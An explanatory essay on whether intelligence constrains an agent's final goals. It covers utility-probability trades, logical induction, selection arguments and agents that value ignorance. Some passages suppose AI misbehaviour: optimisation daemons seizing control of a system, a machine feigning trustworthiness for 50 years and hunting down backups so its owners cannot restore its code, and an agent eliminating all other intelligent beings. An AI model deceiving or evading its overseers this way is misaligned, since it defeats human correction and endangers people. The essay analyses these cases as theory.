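Suppose a paperclip maker thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and has to choose where to work. A covered yard produces 6 paperclips in any weather, while an open yard produces 14 if it is dry and none if it rains. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but values each paperclip made in the rain half as much as one made in dry weather.

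| | Rain | Dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Covered yard | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Open yard | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Second agent's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Covered yard | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Open yard | 0 | 14 | 4⅔ |

Both agents choose the open yard because the second agent's totals are two-thirds of the first agent's, and multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. In Taylor's general version, P(w) is the probability of a world state w, and [e(w)] is 1 if a condition e (here, rain) holds in w and 0 otherwise. The new probability P′(w) is proportional to P(w) × (1 + [e(w)]), and the new utility is U′(o) = U(o) / (1 + [e(w)]), where o is the outcome. The factors of 1 + [e(w)] cancel when the new probability is multiplied by the new utility.

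However, the formula for U′ defines the utility of an outcome o, while its right-hand side also depends on the state w. If the outcome is just "6 paperclips", it would have to be worth both 3 and 6. The definition works only if the outcome includes the weather, or if utility may depend on the state as well as the outcome. If the second agent valued all paperclips equally, it would expect 6 from the covered yard and 4⅔ from the open one, and would choose differently from the first agent.

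Decision theorists often rule out this kind of trade by assumption. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, in a well-formed problem the value of a consequence does not depend on the state that produces it, and each consequence is detailed enough to settle everything the agent intrinsically cares about. Replacing "6 paperclips" with "6 paperclips made in the rain" meets both conditions and still allows the trade. But then the second agent has a different goal from the first, because it cares about the weather when paperclips are made.

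Nobody could detect that difference from the agents' choices alone. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) examines the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for inferring beliefs and utilities from choices. If two probability assignments p and q both give every state a positive probability, multiplying the utility of outcomes in each state by p/q for that state exactly offsets a switch from p to q. One could therefore describe every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, for instance that all states are equally likely. Stricter axioms of the same kind would not solve the problem.

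However, Baccelli also points out that although the trade leaves beliefs almost completely undetermined, it preserves the ranking of outcomes, and of the differences between them, in every state the agent thinks possible. In the example, both agents prefer more paperclips to fewer, whatever the weather. A trade can shift concern from one state to another, but it cannot turn a paperclip maximiser into a staple maximiser.

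Abram Demski describes a more radical trade in *probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post that Taylor builds on. It uses a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which every event, including the agent's own acts, has a probability and an expected utility. Demski draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its expected utility, so steeper arrows are better. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle, within limits, changes the probabilities and utilities but not the ranking of events. His example is a traveller choosing between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right to bandits (−1). In another, equally likely world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller goes left because more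 is at stake in the first world. After a 30-degree rotation, the traveller still goes left, but now regards going left as evidence of being in the second world, where right is better.

A commenter asked how the traveller's choice could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world, and suspected that the picture does not suit decision-making. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird, but called it a counterintuitive consequence of Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, and thought that Savage's axioms exclude it only by "cheating". The traveller's ranking of events stays the same however one interprets the correlation. If a final goal is such a ranking, rotating the arrows changes the description of the traveller but not the traveller's goal.

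The two paperclip makers also act alike after learning something new. If both see dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, the first agent's probability of rain rises to 2/3 and the second's to 4/5, and both move to the covered yard. Each still has the utility function it started with. The trade therefore shows that an observer may be unable to tell which utility function an agent has, not that the function changes as the agent learns. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and a programmer who writes a utility function into an agent does not have to infer it from behaviour.

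Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about coherence, and anticipates the objection that the utility function and the prior could both be independent of intelligence, with only the rest of an agent's beliefs changing. Arbital similarly notes that, by default, all Bayesian priors are equally stable under reflection. Taylor doubts that anyone can separate a fixed prior from the beliefs that change with thought.

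Taylor also thinks Yudkowsky's story of aliens who pay for paperclips depends on the same trade. Yudkowsky finds it easier to get readers to imagine a strange belief, that paperclips bring wealth, than a strange desire. An intelligent person would keep revising that belief, for example by asking which aliens were likely to pay. This is true of the paid worker, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no beliefs about payment to revise. Taylor suggests imagining the payment in the distant future, perhaps in another universe, so that belief in it works more like a final value. This makes the two cases more alike by removing most of the evidence that could change the worker's mind, and with it much of the reason to expect the worker's behaviour to change.

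### Reasoning with limited computation

An ideal Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Real agents have to guess whether a mathematical statement is true before anyone has proved or refuted it. Logical induction is an algorithm that makes such guesses by simulating a betting market. A growing number of programs trade on mathematical statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Taylor treats it as the best available theoretical model of reasoning with limited computation.

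Logical induction does not fit diagonality. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The theorem prover never settles bets on these statements, so their prices can converge to almost any value, and two logical inductors could run forever and still disagree about them.

These prices also move from where they started. Suppose an undecidable statement S is priced at 0.70 and "not S" at 0.60. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader who sells both for 1.30 will owe at most 1 and is sure to gain at least 0.30. Traders will keep selling until the two prices add up to about 1, perhaps at 0.54 and 0.46, or at 0.80 and 0.20. Nobody can list in advance which statements are undecidable, so these prices can't be set aside as a fixed "value-like" part of the system. Some prices converge on the truth and others move without doing so, and it is hard to tell which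 is which.

Taylor connects this with goals by imagining a symbol for utility added to the language in which the market trades. The market would then price statements such as "this outcome has a utility of at least 5", and more thinking would change the prices. Whether that amounts to a change of goal depends on how the designers define the symbol. If they define utility as the number of paperclips in a completely described outcome, the theorem prover can eventually settle every case, so the price changes are improving estimates of a fixed goal. If the definition leaves some cases open, reasoning fills the gaps, and a slightly different market would fill them differently. Such an agent does not seem to have discovered what its goal was all along, but it has not abandoned a goal either, because it had none for those cases. This is more of a problem for a goal such as "do what is good for people"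 than for counting paperclips.

One commenter objected that the tractability condition already covers this. If the best way to achieve a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the goal itself is difficult, and strong orthogonality allows for that. The objection works when the undecidable statement is about how to achieve a clear goal, but not when the uncertainty is about what the goal is. Taylor replied that she was arguing against both strong orthogonality and diagonality, so an argument against one did not have to establish the other.

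The tiling agents that Arbital cites are a better counterexample, because they are uncertain about logic and still accept any utility function. A separate utility function is therefore possible in principle, though perhaps not in an efficient agent. Taylor also reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary Bayesian updating. Success would have made a fixed prior over logical facts more plausible, but their failure is only modest evidence that the reinterpretation is impossible.

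She also argues that simple designs with separate beliefs and values tend to break down as computing power grows. A very large search over programs may find an optimisation daemon, a program that pursues its own ends and takes control of the system. In a logical inductor, for example, a trader might manipulate prices so that people or machines acting on them create a copy of the trader in the real world. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to build an agent with a chosen goal. But the daemon has goals of its own, so a takeover is evidence that some agents lose their goals, not that highly intelligent agents cannot have them.

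### Symmetries that thinking reveals

Taylor observes that people who think more about certain questions tend to give up distinctions that once mattered to them. Some conclude that survival does not require keeping the same atoms, because atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, or that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious. Others conclude that most people are too averse to risk. She does not endorse these conclusions, but thinks they illustrate how more intelligent agents will notice more symmetries between the things they value and adjust their values to respect them. Geraschenko also gave symmetry as an example of something that, once understood, would probably exclude more goals.

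Attitudes to risk show how this can happen. Suppose a woman would turn down a fair coin flip that would win her $110 or lose her $100, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility and an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, its value must fall by at least one-eleventh for every $210 she gains. After gaining $10,000, she would value another dollar at most about 1% as much as she does now. Almost nobody's concern for money falls that fast, so she may decide to accept the bet. But money is mostly a means to other things, so she has probably corrected a mistake about how to get what she wants.

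The other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a man wants to survive and assumes this means keeping his atoms. After learning some physics, he could say either that he has found out what survival consists of or that he has stopped caring about his atoms. Reflective stability offers a rough test. An agent that expected an argument to change its final goal should avoid the argument, or at least avoid being moved by it, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill. People who are curious about personal identity usually welcome arguments about it, which suggests they see the result as a discovery. The test is unreliable for humans, though, because people often cannot say which of their goals are final. Taylor notes that someone can switch between calling altruism and calling self-interest their basic motive without behaving any differently.

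Resolving a conflict between firm moral beliefs comes closest to a real change of values. The Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics is that an enormous population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent lives. It follows from premises that many people find obvious, so someone who rejects it has to give up a premise. As with the three fruits, logic requires a change but does not determine which one. Whatever the person gives up mattered to them, and they might reasonably have given up something else.

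None of this would change the goal of a paperclip maximiser that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips. It might notice that paperclips and staples are alike in every way that matters to people, but that would not affect its ranking. The symmetry argument therefore applies mainly to agents whose goals are vague, conflicting or open to argument. The evidence for the general pattern is also weak, because people who spend years on these questions differ from others in more than how much they have thought, and they influence each other.

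### Replies, and what the thesis means for alignment

One commenter argued that weak orthogonality still holds despite these arguments, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could reach, by some path of learning, any coherent utility function defined over an ontology that closely matches reality. The commenter thought that only daemons threatened this conclusion and was confident that people could design defences against them. The commenter added that nobody is close to being able to say how often various ways of building agents would lead to each goal.

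This seems mostly right as a claim about possibility, but its two conditions narrow it considerably. They exclude incoherent goals and goals defined in terms that a realistic picture of the world would not contain, and Taylor argues separately that even "paperclip" becomes an unnatural category as an agent's ontology improves. She is also more interested in strong orthogonality than in the weak form, because she wants to forecast which goals intelligent agents will tend to have, and a possible path may be one that almost no agent takes.

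Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI, asked Taylor in a comment on the post why obliqueness should make alignment less important. He argued that if mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values match what people value or should value, then it matters as much as ever which kind people build. Taylor answered that it matters less because people have less influence over the outcome. She also thought human values would have to be translated into a superintelligence's terms, which would change them. She said aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is probably impossible, though people can still have preferences about modest increases in intelligence and adjust as they go.

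Dai's point holds if one assumes only obliqueness, because goals that do not converge still depend on where they started. The angle measures how much they depend on it. At 3 degrees from the diagonal, the starting goal might make little difference, while at 60 degrees it could make most of the difference. Taylor leaves open how to define the angle, so her thesis alone is not enough to show that alignment matters much less.

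Her claim that alignment is impossible also requires more than obliqueness. People often approve of changes to their values that come from long reflection, and an AI that started with human values and changed in the same way might keep that approval. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Taylor objects that this proposal depends on "what people would want" being a definite thing and on extrapolation through new ontologies being easy. The fruit buyer example shows why the first worry is reasonable, since more thought would lead the buyer to one of three favourites, and the buyer might approve of any of them afterwards. But this suggests that several answers are acceptable, not that none are.

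Dai was uncertain about the underlying philosophy and wanted to keep options open, perhaps by pausing AI development or by having some trustworthy group secure influence over the long-term future. Dai argued that dismissing this aim requires confidence that several philosophical positions are false. For example, there might be a general method for carrying values from one ontology to another, and Dai considered the failure to find one so far very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replied that past attempts to control the whole future have mostly gone badly. She also compared Dai's reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by claiming a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. She called her thesis a conjecture that someone could refute by producing a theory of agents with separate beliefs and values that resists daemons.

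The comparison with Pascal's mugging seems unfair unless the chance that Taylor is wrong is tiny, and she does not claim that it is. Her objection about past attempts to control the future is stronger, but it concerns the risks of giving any group that much power, and those risks would be just as serious if orthogonality were true.

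## The view that the limits favour some goals over others

Taylor expects greater intelligence to change agents' goals, but not to lead every agent to the same ones. Two other writers suggest that the change would favour particular goals. Paul Christiano suspects that some kinds of goal burden powerful agents more than others, and that human values may be one of the more burdensome kinds. Nick Land thinks competition favours the growth of intelligence itself above all other goals. Neither view supports the hope that a superintelligence would become kind through reasoning.

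### Christiano's three mechanisms

Christiano gave his reasons in the comments on Arbital's entry on the orthogonality thesis, where Yudkowsky had put his confidence in the thesis at 99%. The only argument Christiano found robust was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, which leaves open how efficient a real agent with that goal would be. According to Arbital, he thought there was a significant probability that only some tractable goals are stable under reflection in powerful agents with limited computing power. Human-friendly goals might not be among them. He did not think this was the most likely possibility, but he expected most plausible ways for the thesis to fail to be bad news.

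One mechanism he suggests is that agents that only want to spread their influence have an advantage. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which become good at multiplying themselves whether or not this helps the agent. An agent that wants people to flourish has to keep spending effort on suppressing them. An agent that only wants to spread could save some of that effort and let competition reshape its character. Taylor's optimisation daemons pose a similar danger, but Christiano suggests that guarding against it may take some agents more effort than others. He allows that every agent might need the same effort just to behave competently, in which case the advantage would disappear.

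Training may also favour some goals over others. A powerful agent may need to keep retraining parts of itself, and training needs a score, which the agent can compute only from its sense data. Training may therefore work reliably only for goals about sense data, which may also survive changes in ontology more easily. In the comments, Christiano made the milder claim that aiming such methods at anything beyond the senses might take a constant fraction of an agent's resources. If the fraction were a tenth, an agent that cared about the world would stay about 10% behind one that cared only about its sense data, however sophisticated both became.

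The remaining mechanism depends on how complex the goal is. The orthogonality thesis is easiest to believe if an agent consists mostly of all-purpose machinery that a small goal module directs. Christiano suggests that this might not work, because medium-sized computations may serve a goal only if it is already built into them. Suppose, to use his figure, that an agent devotes 0.0000001% of its storage, or one part in a billion, to its goal. A goal that takes 100 bits to describe then fits into a component of 100 billion bits, while one that takes a million bits needs a component of a million billion bits. Smaller components have to work without the full goal, so an agent with the complex goal must leave more of its parts unguided or use more storage to guide them. Describing the complex goal indirectly would reduce this disadvantage but might not remove it.

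Of the three mechanisms, only the one based on complexity clearly counts against human values more than paperclips. A paperclip maximiser also has to suppress processes that multiply for their own sake, and it too cares about something beyond its sensors. Christiano's judgement that human values are more likely to fail therefore seems to depend mainly on complexity. He offered all three mechanisms as possible examples, and thought it more important that nobody understands such systems well enough to be 99% confident.

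### What an efficiency loss costs

Christiano called a small loss of efficiency "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic" and supported this with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies a lot for reasons unrelated to values, so he treats it as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. He sets the standard deviation at a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects have between half and twice the typical productivity.

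Suppose one project's values cost it a fraction *d* of its productivity. On a logarithmic scale the handicap is ln(1 − *d*), and each project's luck has a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.693. The difference between two independent amounts of luck has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or about 0.980. The handicapped project therefore wins with probability

Φ( ln(1 − *d*) / 0.980 ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

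| Handicap | ln(1 − *d*) | Divided by 0.980 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | −0.051 | −0.052 | 48% |
| 20% | −0.223 | −0.228 | 41% |
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.707 | 24% |

Christiano gave the figure for 5%, and the others follow from the same formula. A 5% handicap lowers the chance of winning by only about two percentage points because luck usually matters far more. The effect is smaller still if the project with good values was unlikely to lose anyway. Combining this with his other views, Christiano guessed that the total loss might be tenths of a percent and hoped that even a little coordination between the projects would avoid it.

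He also noted that a longer race or more competitors would make the loss worse. Over a longer race, the handicap remains while luck averages out. If each project drew its luck afresh in 100 independent periods, and the higher average on the logarithmic scale won, a 5% handicap would reduce the chance of winning to about 30%. With 1,000 periods, the chance would be about 5%. A project with a 5% handicap against nine rivals without one has a chance of about 8.9% instead of 10%, so it loses 11% of its chance, compared with 4% in a race between two.

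Christiano worried more that people could easily convince themselves that an approach was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as effective. In his model, a project that is 10% as productive as its rival still wins about 0.9% of the time, while one that is 0.0001% as productive practically never does. He therefore preferred to aim for methods whose efficiency approaches that of their rivals, unless that turns out to be impossible.

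### Strategies that some agents cannot copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes two possible handicaps for good values. It may be hard to get an AI to pursue them, which is a problem that technical research could solve. Their content may also be a handicap, and this would remain even if every AI did exactly what its builders intended.

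A natural reply is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that an agent with good values can do whatever a paperclip maximiser does to gain resources. The two need to differ only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes something worthwhile. If this is right, an agent's values don't put it at a disadvantage in the competition for resources.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he compares to a locust, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn the whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy could not do the same without destroying the resources it wanted. It also could not negotiate a deal for both sides to waste less, which a paperclip maximiser would accept, because the locust values the burning itself. Carlsmith says the size of the locust's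 advantage depends on the physics of space colonisation, on which he claims no expertise.

His other, less exotic examples are that agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, may reject an effective strategy because it causes great suffering, and may have frail human bodies to protect. An agent that doesn't care whether its descendants share its values also avoids the work of preventing drift, much as Christiano's spreading agent avoids policing itself. Most of these handicaps would affect a humane agent much more than a paperclip maximiser, so they are a reason to expect human values to do worse than paperclips even if complexity itself is no disadvantage.

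### The argument from selection

Land makes the stronger claim that the only final goals that matter are the drives usually classed as instrumental, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. He argues that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones. Improving one's own intelligence helps with all the other drives, so he expects a mind devoted to it to outcompete any mind bound to some outside purpose.

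Land also rewrites the story of Gandhi's pill, so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. In Land's view, refusing puts fixed values above thought, which he considers self-undermining. But Gandhi can refuse without contradicting himself. He can think well enough to see that a person with unpredictable values might do terrible things, and he can look for a safer way to become more intelligent. He might accept if the benefits were large enough and the risk small enough, but he would still be judging by his present values.

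*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, develops Land's view into an argument about selection. It covers agents that arise through realistic training, modify themselves and compete in complicated environments. Unlike a claw, which is useful in one niche, intelligence is useful across niches. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake never has to choose between its goal and what helps it compete, as agents with other goals sometimes do. For this reason, lumpenspace expects the winners over time to be agents that value intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world.

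The evidence from human history is mixed. lumpenspace points out that primate urges for status and exploration now drive people to build rockets and study abstract mathematics, which suggests that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But people also use contraception and build monasteries, which lumpenspace describes as a rebellion against the process that shaped them. If intelligence lets agents ignore what selection favours, it is less clear that selection will determine the goals of agents much more intelligent than people.

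In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values are not arbitrary, because they came from Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they run short of resources. This explains where human values came from, but competition between very different minds could produce very different values.

### The cost of carrying a thin goal

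lumpenspace calls a goal like maximising paperclips "semantically thin" and lists what an agent would have to do to keep it:

- learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep "paperclip" meaningful as its theories of the world change;
- keep caring about paperclips after realising that the goal was an accident of training;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
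- defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

Every competitor has to learn science and defend itself, so these needs don't put the paperclip maximiser at a disadvantage. Realising that a goal was an accident is a problem only if the realisation weakens the goal. One commenter objected that people know their values are by-products of evolution and care about them anyway.

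Translating a goal into new theories takes work whether the goal is paperclips or intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that intelligence can grow in endlessly many ways, since mathematics alone can grow in many directions. An agent that values intelligence must therefore keep deciding what counts as more of it. The paperclip maximiser's greatest disadvantage is that it must resist adaptive changes, which resembles Christiano's point about internal processes. An agent that values intelligence might find this easier, but it would also have to stop its successors from abandoning intelligence and merely reproducing.

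The force of the selection argument depends on how large the handicap is and how often agents compete. Suppose two kinds of agent multiply in rounds, and one ends each round with 1% fewer copies than it would without its handicap. After 500 rounds, its numbers relative to its rival's have fallen to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of their starting value. If the handicap is one part in a billion, the ratio takes about 700 million rounds to halve. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so a race to settle them cannot go on forever. The argument needs a substantial handicap or a very long competition, and lumpenspace does not establish either.

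### Instrumental goals and a single winner

Arbital's point about curiosity, that a capable paperclip maximiser would study physics anyway, also counts against the selection argument. Arbital compares this to fetching milk from the refrigerator, which isn't much harder to do because you want to drink the milk than because you love fetching it. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, an online discussion of Millidge's talk, extends the point to emotions and play. The commenter argues that an AI good enough at strategy can work out when to act curious, playful or angry, and that this should be no harder for it than working out quantum mechanics.

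lumpenspace grants that an agent need not value curiosity for its own sake in order to explore, but denies that this settles which motives survive reflection and unforeseen events. This reply has some force for agents that plan badly, because a built-in love of learning may lead them to discoveries whose use they could not have predicted. It has less force for a superintelligence, which would know from experience that apparently useless research often pays off and could fund it for that reason.

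The same objection is also a problem for the hope that competition will produce humane values again. The commenter who thinks AI can do without built-in curiosity adds that friendship is real only if a friend matters for their own sake. If strategic cooperation works just as well, competition gives an AI no reason to develop real friendship.

A single agent might also win before a disadvantage that acts slowly has any effect, and then prevent further competition. lumpenspace answers that even a dominant agent would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully model, and that all of these tasks reward intelligence. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire were dominant and still declined. But these tasks give a dominant paperclip maximiser a reason to be intelligent without giving it a reason to stop wanting paperclips.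 The empires are also a weak comparison, because their rulers died and their subjects had aims of their own, whereas a machine might copy its goal almost without error.

lumpenspace names several findings that would count against the argument. They include capable models that keep their training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards general power. A finding that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence would also count against it.

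### What selection would favour

Competition may not favour intelligence even if it does favour some goals. Carlsmith's locusts, for example, would need only enough intelligence to keep spreading. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay points to ants, which succeed without being clever, and suggests that if copying takes few resources, competition might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. lumpenspace replies that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the environment faster than ants could adapt. In a related exchange, one commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so competition removes any intelligence whose benefits don't make up for the energy it uses. Others answered that the most intelligent species on Earth also controls the most resources. That is evidence that intelligence has been worth its energy so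 far, but this might change once technology approaches its physical limits.

The result also depends on who or what does the selecting. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that organisms want dominance because their ancestors competed for resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness. He expects this to make the systems submissive, even sycophantic. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will share animals' ambitions, but it applies only while people do the selecting. Agents that earned their own resources and copied themselves would face selection pressures more like those on organisms.

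Heylighen also thinks that a single rigid goal would make an agent less intelligent. A paperclip maximiser that tried to judge everything by its effect on paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes and countless other obstacles, as well as how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but allows rust. The difficulty of working out which facts and consequences are relevant is called the frame problem. Organisms cope with it through many partly conflicting drives, each picking out something that matters. If Heylighen is right, a paperclip maximiser would have more trouble than an agent with something like human values, the reverse of what Christiano expects. But an agent with one final goal can still learn shortcuts about what is relevant, as a factory manager does, so the argument counts against exhaustive calculation more than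 against simple goals.

lumpenspace accepts that selection for intelligence would not make AI friendly, and expects a real superintelligence might be indifferent to human survival. The essay nevertheless suggests that a future without humans need not be worthless, because other minds might also produce understanding and beauty. That is a separate moral claim, and the selection argument gives no support to it. Competition could just as well remove the consciousness, leisure and concern for the weak that Carlsmith lists among the things people value.

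If selection does favour such goals, building an AI with humane values would not be enough to make those values last. Carlsmith says the classic remedy is to prevent or constrain the relevant kind of competition. That would require an agent or agreement strong enough to restrain selection, and lumpenspace doubts anyone could maintain one.

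## Goals that need the agent to be ignorant or unintelligent

Taylor, Christiano and Land describe pressures that could slowly change or defeat ordinary goals. Goals about the agent's own mind can conflict with intelligence more directly. An agent might want to be stupid, or never to learn who sent an anonymous letter, or to go on believing that its maker was a genius whatever the evidence. Being stupid would make the agent bad at prediction and planning, while not knowing who sent a letter would leave those skills intact and deprive it of only one fact. Protecting a belief may require the agent to distort its own reasoning, and the harm this does depends on what other questions the belief affects.

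### Wanting to be stupid

An agent can coherently want to be stupid, because it can rank futures by how unintelligent it would be in each. Bostrom and Armstrong both expected such an agent to lose its intelligence before long. A program with access to its own code could make itself stupid by deleting the part that plans.

Achieving such a goal safely and permanently, however, may take all the intelligence the agent has. Suppose a machine wants only to be stupid for as many of the next 1,000 years as possible. If it deletes its planning code today, there is an 80% chance that its owners will soon restore it from a backup and lock the code against further changes, so it can expect about 200 stupid years. If it first spends 50 years earning its owners' trust and finding every backup, the chance of restoration falls to 2%, and it can expect about 931 stupid years (98% of 950). The machine therefore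 has good reason to stay intelligent for those 50 years, and perhaps to become more intelligent first.

An agent that wants to be stupid could also build a second machine to keep it stupid. The second machine's goal is about another mind, so it can succeed and remain highly intelligent indefinitely. The goal of stupidity therefore conflicts with high intelligence only when an agent wants it for itself. A superintelligence devoted to keeping another agent stupid is as possible as one devoted to making paperclips.

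An agent that wants to be stupid after some date T has no reason to lose its intelligence earlier, and it has a reason to keep it, since intelligence helps it prepare. If T is a million years away, the agent can stay intelligent with this goal for a million years. Armstrong's doubt that an agent aiming at inefficiency would ever have become intelligent is also weaker here, because learning helps the agent until T. An agent that wants to be stupid at some point, with no deadline, may never become stupid, because if waiting carries no risk, it never has more reason to act today than tomorrow. Armstrong's exclusion covers both goals, since both refer to the agent's intelligence, but a highly intelligent agent could hold either one for a very long time.

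The goal "let there be no intelligent agents" applies to the agent only as one member of a class. Suppose an agent wants to minimise the total number of years that intelligent beings live. Each year it survives adds one year to the total, so it should continue as long as it prevents more than one such year annually. It would want to eliminate everyone else first, and then guard against new intelligent life for as long as any might evolve. It could end its own existence sooner only if it could build an unintelligent device that guarded equally well. Its goal does eventually require its own end, but only after everyone else is gone.

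### What a free fact is worth

An agent that wants to avoid one particular fact keeps its general abilities, so the important question is how much worse its decisions are without that fact. The statistician I. J. Good gave a way to calculate this in a 1967 paper. He proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse, by its own estimate, by looking at free information before choosing.

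Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem to philosophers who held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On this view, a horse's chance of winning given only the jockey's name is as correct as its chance given all the relevant evidence, which makes it hard to explain why a gambler should prefer to use more evidence. Good answered by treating probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief and asking which of them lead to better choices. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

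Good's proof compares choosing an act now with choosing one after an experiment. Let Hᵢ be the hypotheses, one of which is true, let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true, and let Eₖ be the possible results of the experiment.

1. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility, so it expects maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
2. An agent that looks first can pick a different act after each result. It expects Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
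3. P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), since both are the probability that Hᵢ is true and the result is Eₖ. Write f(j, k) for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ. Looking first is then worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).
4. Exactly one result will occur, so adding f(j, k) over all results gives back the ordinary expected utility of act j. Choosing now is therefore worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).
5. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because an agent that may choose separately after each result could always choose the same act every time.

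The two values are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result.

For example, suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and an agent can bet on heads or tails. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays 0. If the agent doesn't look at the coin, its expected payment is 5. If it looks, it is sure to get 10, so looking is worth 5. Asking a witness who is right 80% of the time raises the expected payment to 8, so it is worth 3. Asking a witness who is right half the time leaves the expected payment at 5.

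The proof assumes that looking takes no time, effort or money, that it doesn't affect the coin or the bets, and that the agent will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose well. It also assumes that the utility uᵢⱼ depends only on the act and the true hypothesis, which leaves out any final value the agent places on knowing or not knowing. If the agent gets an extra utility *b* from never finding out how the coin landed, it compares 5 + *b* for not looking with 10 for looking, so it will stay ignorant only if *b* is greater than 5.

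Such an agent is not irrational. Wheeler writes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that Bayesian lore treats every apparent exception to Good's principle as a case where learning has a hidden cost. The lost *b* is such a cost, and the agent does the same thing whether we say that the theorem doesn't apply or that the information was never free.

Some agents avoid free information without valuing ignorance for its own sake. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such agents should choose. Ignorance can also be useful because of how other people respond to it. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe is in less danger from robbers, who gain nothing by threatening him. These cases don't count against the orthogonality thesis, because the ignorance results from how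 the agent makes decisions or is a means to something else.

### How the price of ignorance grows

Not looking at the coin costs the agent half the stake, so the cost rises from 5 to 500 if a correct bet pays 1,000 instead of 10. The cost also rises with the number of decisions that depend on the coin. An agent with *b* = 20 would break even with four bets at a stake of 10, and would look if it had a fifth. An agent that values ignorance by a fixed amount may therefore remain ignorant while it is weak, but look once it is powerful enough for the answer to matter, because its other goals would then outweigh its unchanged preference for ignorance.

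An agent that wanted only ignorance would never reach this point, because it would not value the winnings for their own sake. But it would still have less money than a rival that was willing to look at the coin, and money helps with keeping a secret from oneself, as it does with most things.

The loss from staying ignorant of a fact grows much faster when other facts are connected to it. Suppose 20 people each write down how they think the coin landed, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The agent can also bet on what each note says, again for 10 or 0. An agent that looked at everything would win all 21 bets and collect 210. One that wanted to learn nothing about the coin would have to leave every note unread and would expect only 105. It would lose 105 by staying ignorant, compared with 5 when the coin is the only bet.

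A less strict agent might only want to avoid being more than 90% sure. It could read one note, which would make it 80% sure, but it would have to stop there because a second note that agreed would make it about 94% sure. It would collect 10 for the note it had read, expect 8 from the bet on the coin, and expect 6.8 from each of the other 19 notes, because any two notes agree 68% of the time. The total is about 147, which is about 63 less than it could expect without the limit.

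Both agents would also have to avoid seeing whether they had won. Acting on a guess usually produces evidence about whether it was right, so an agent that wants to stay ignorant must avoid observing some consequences of its actions.

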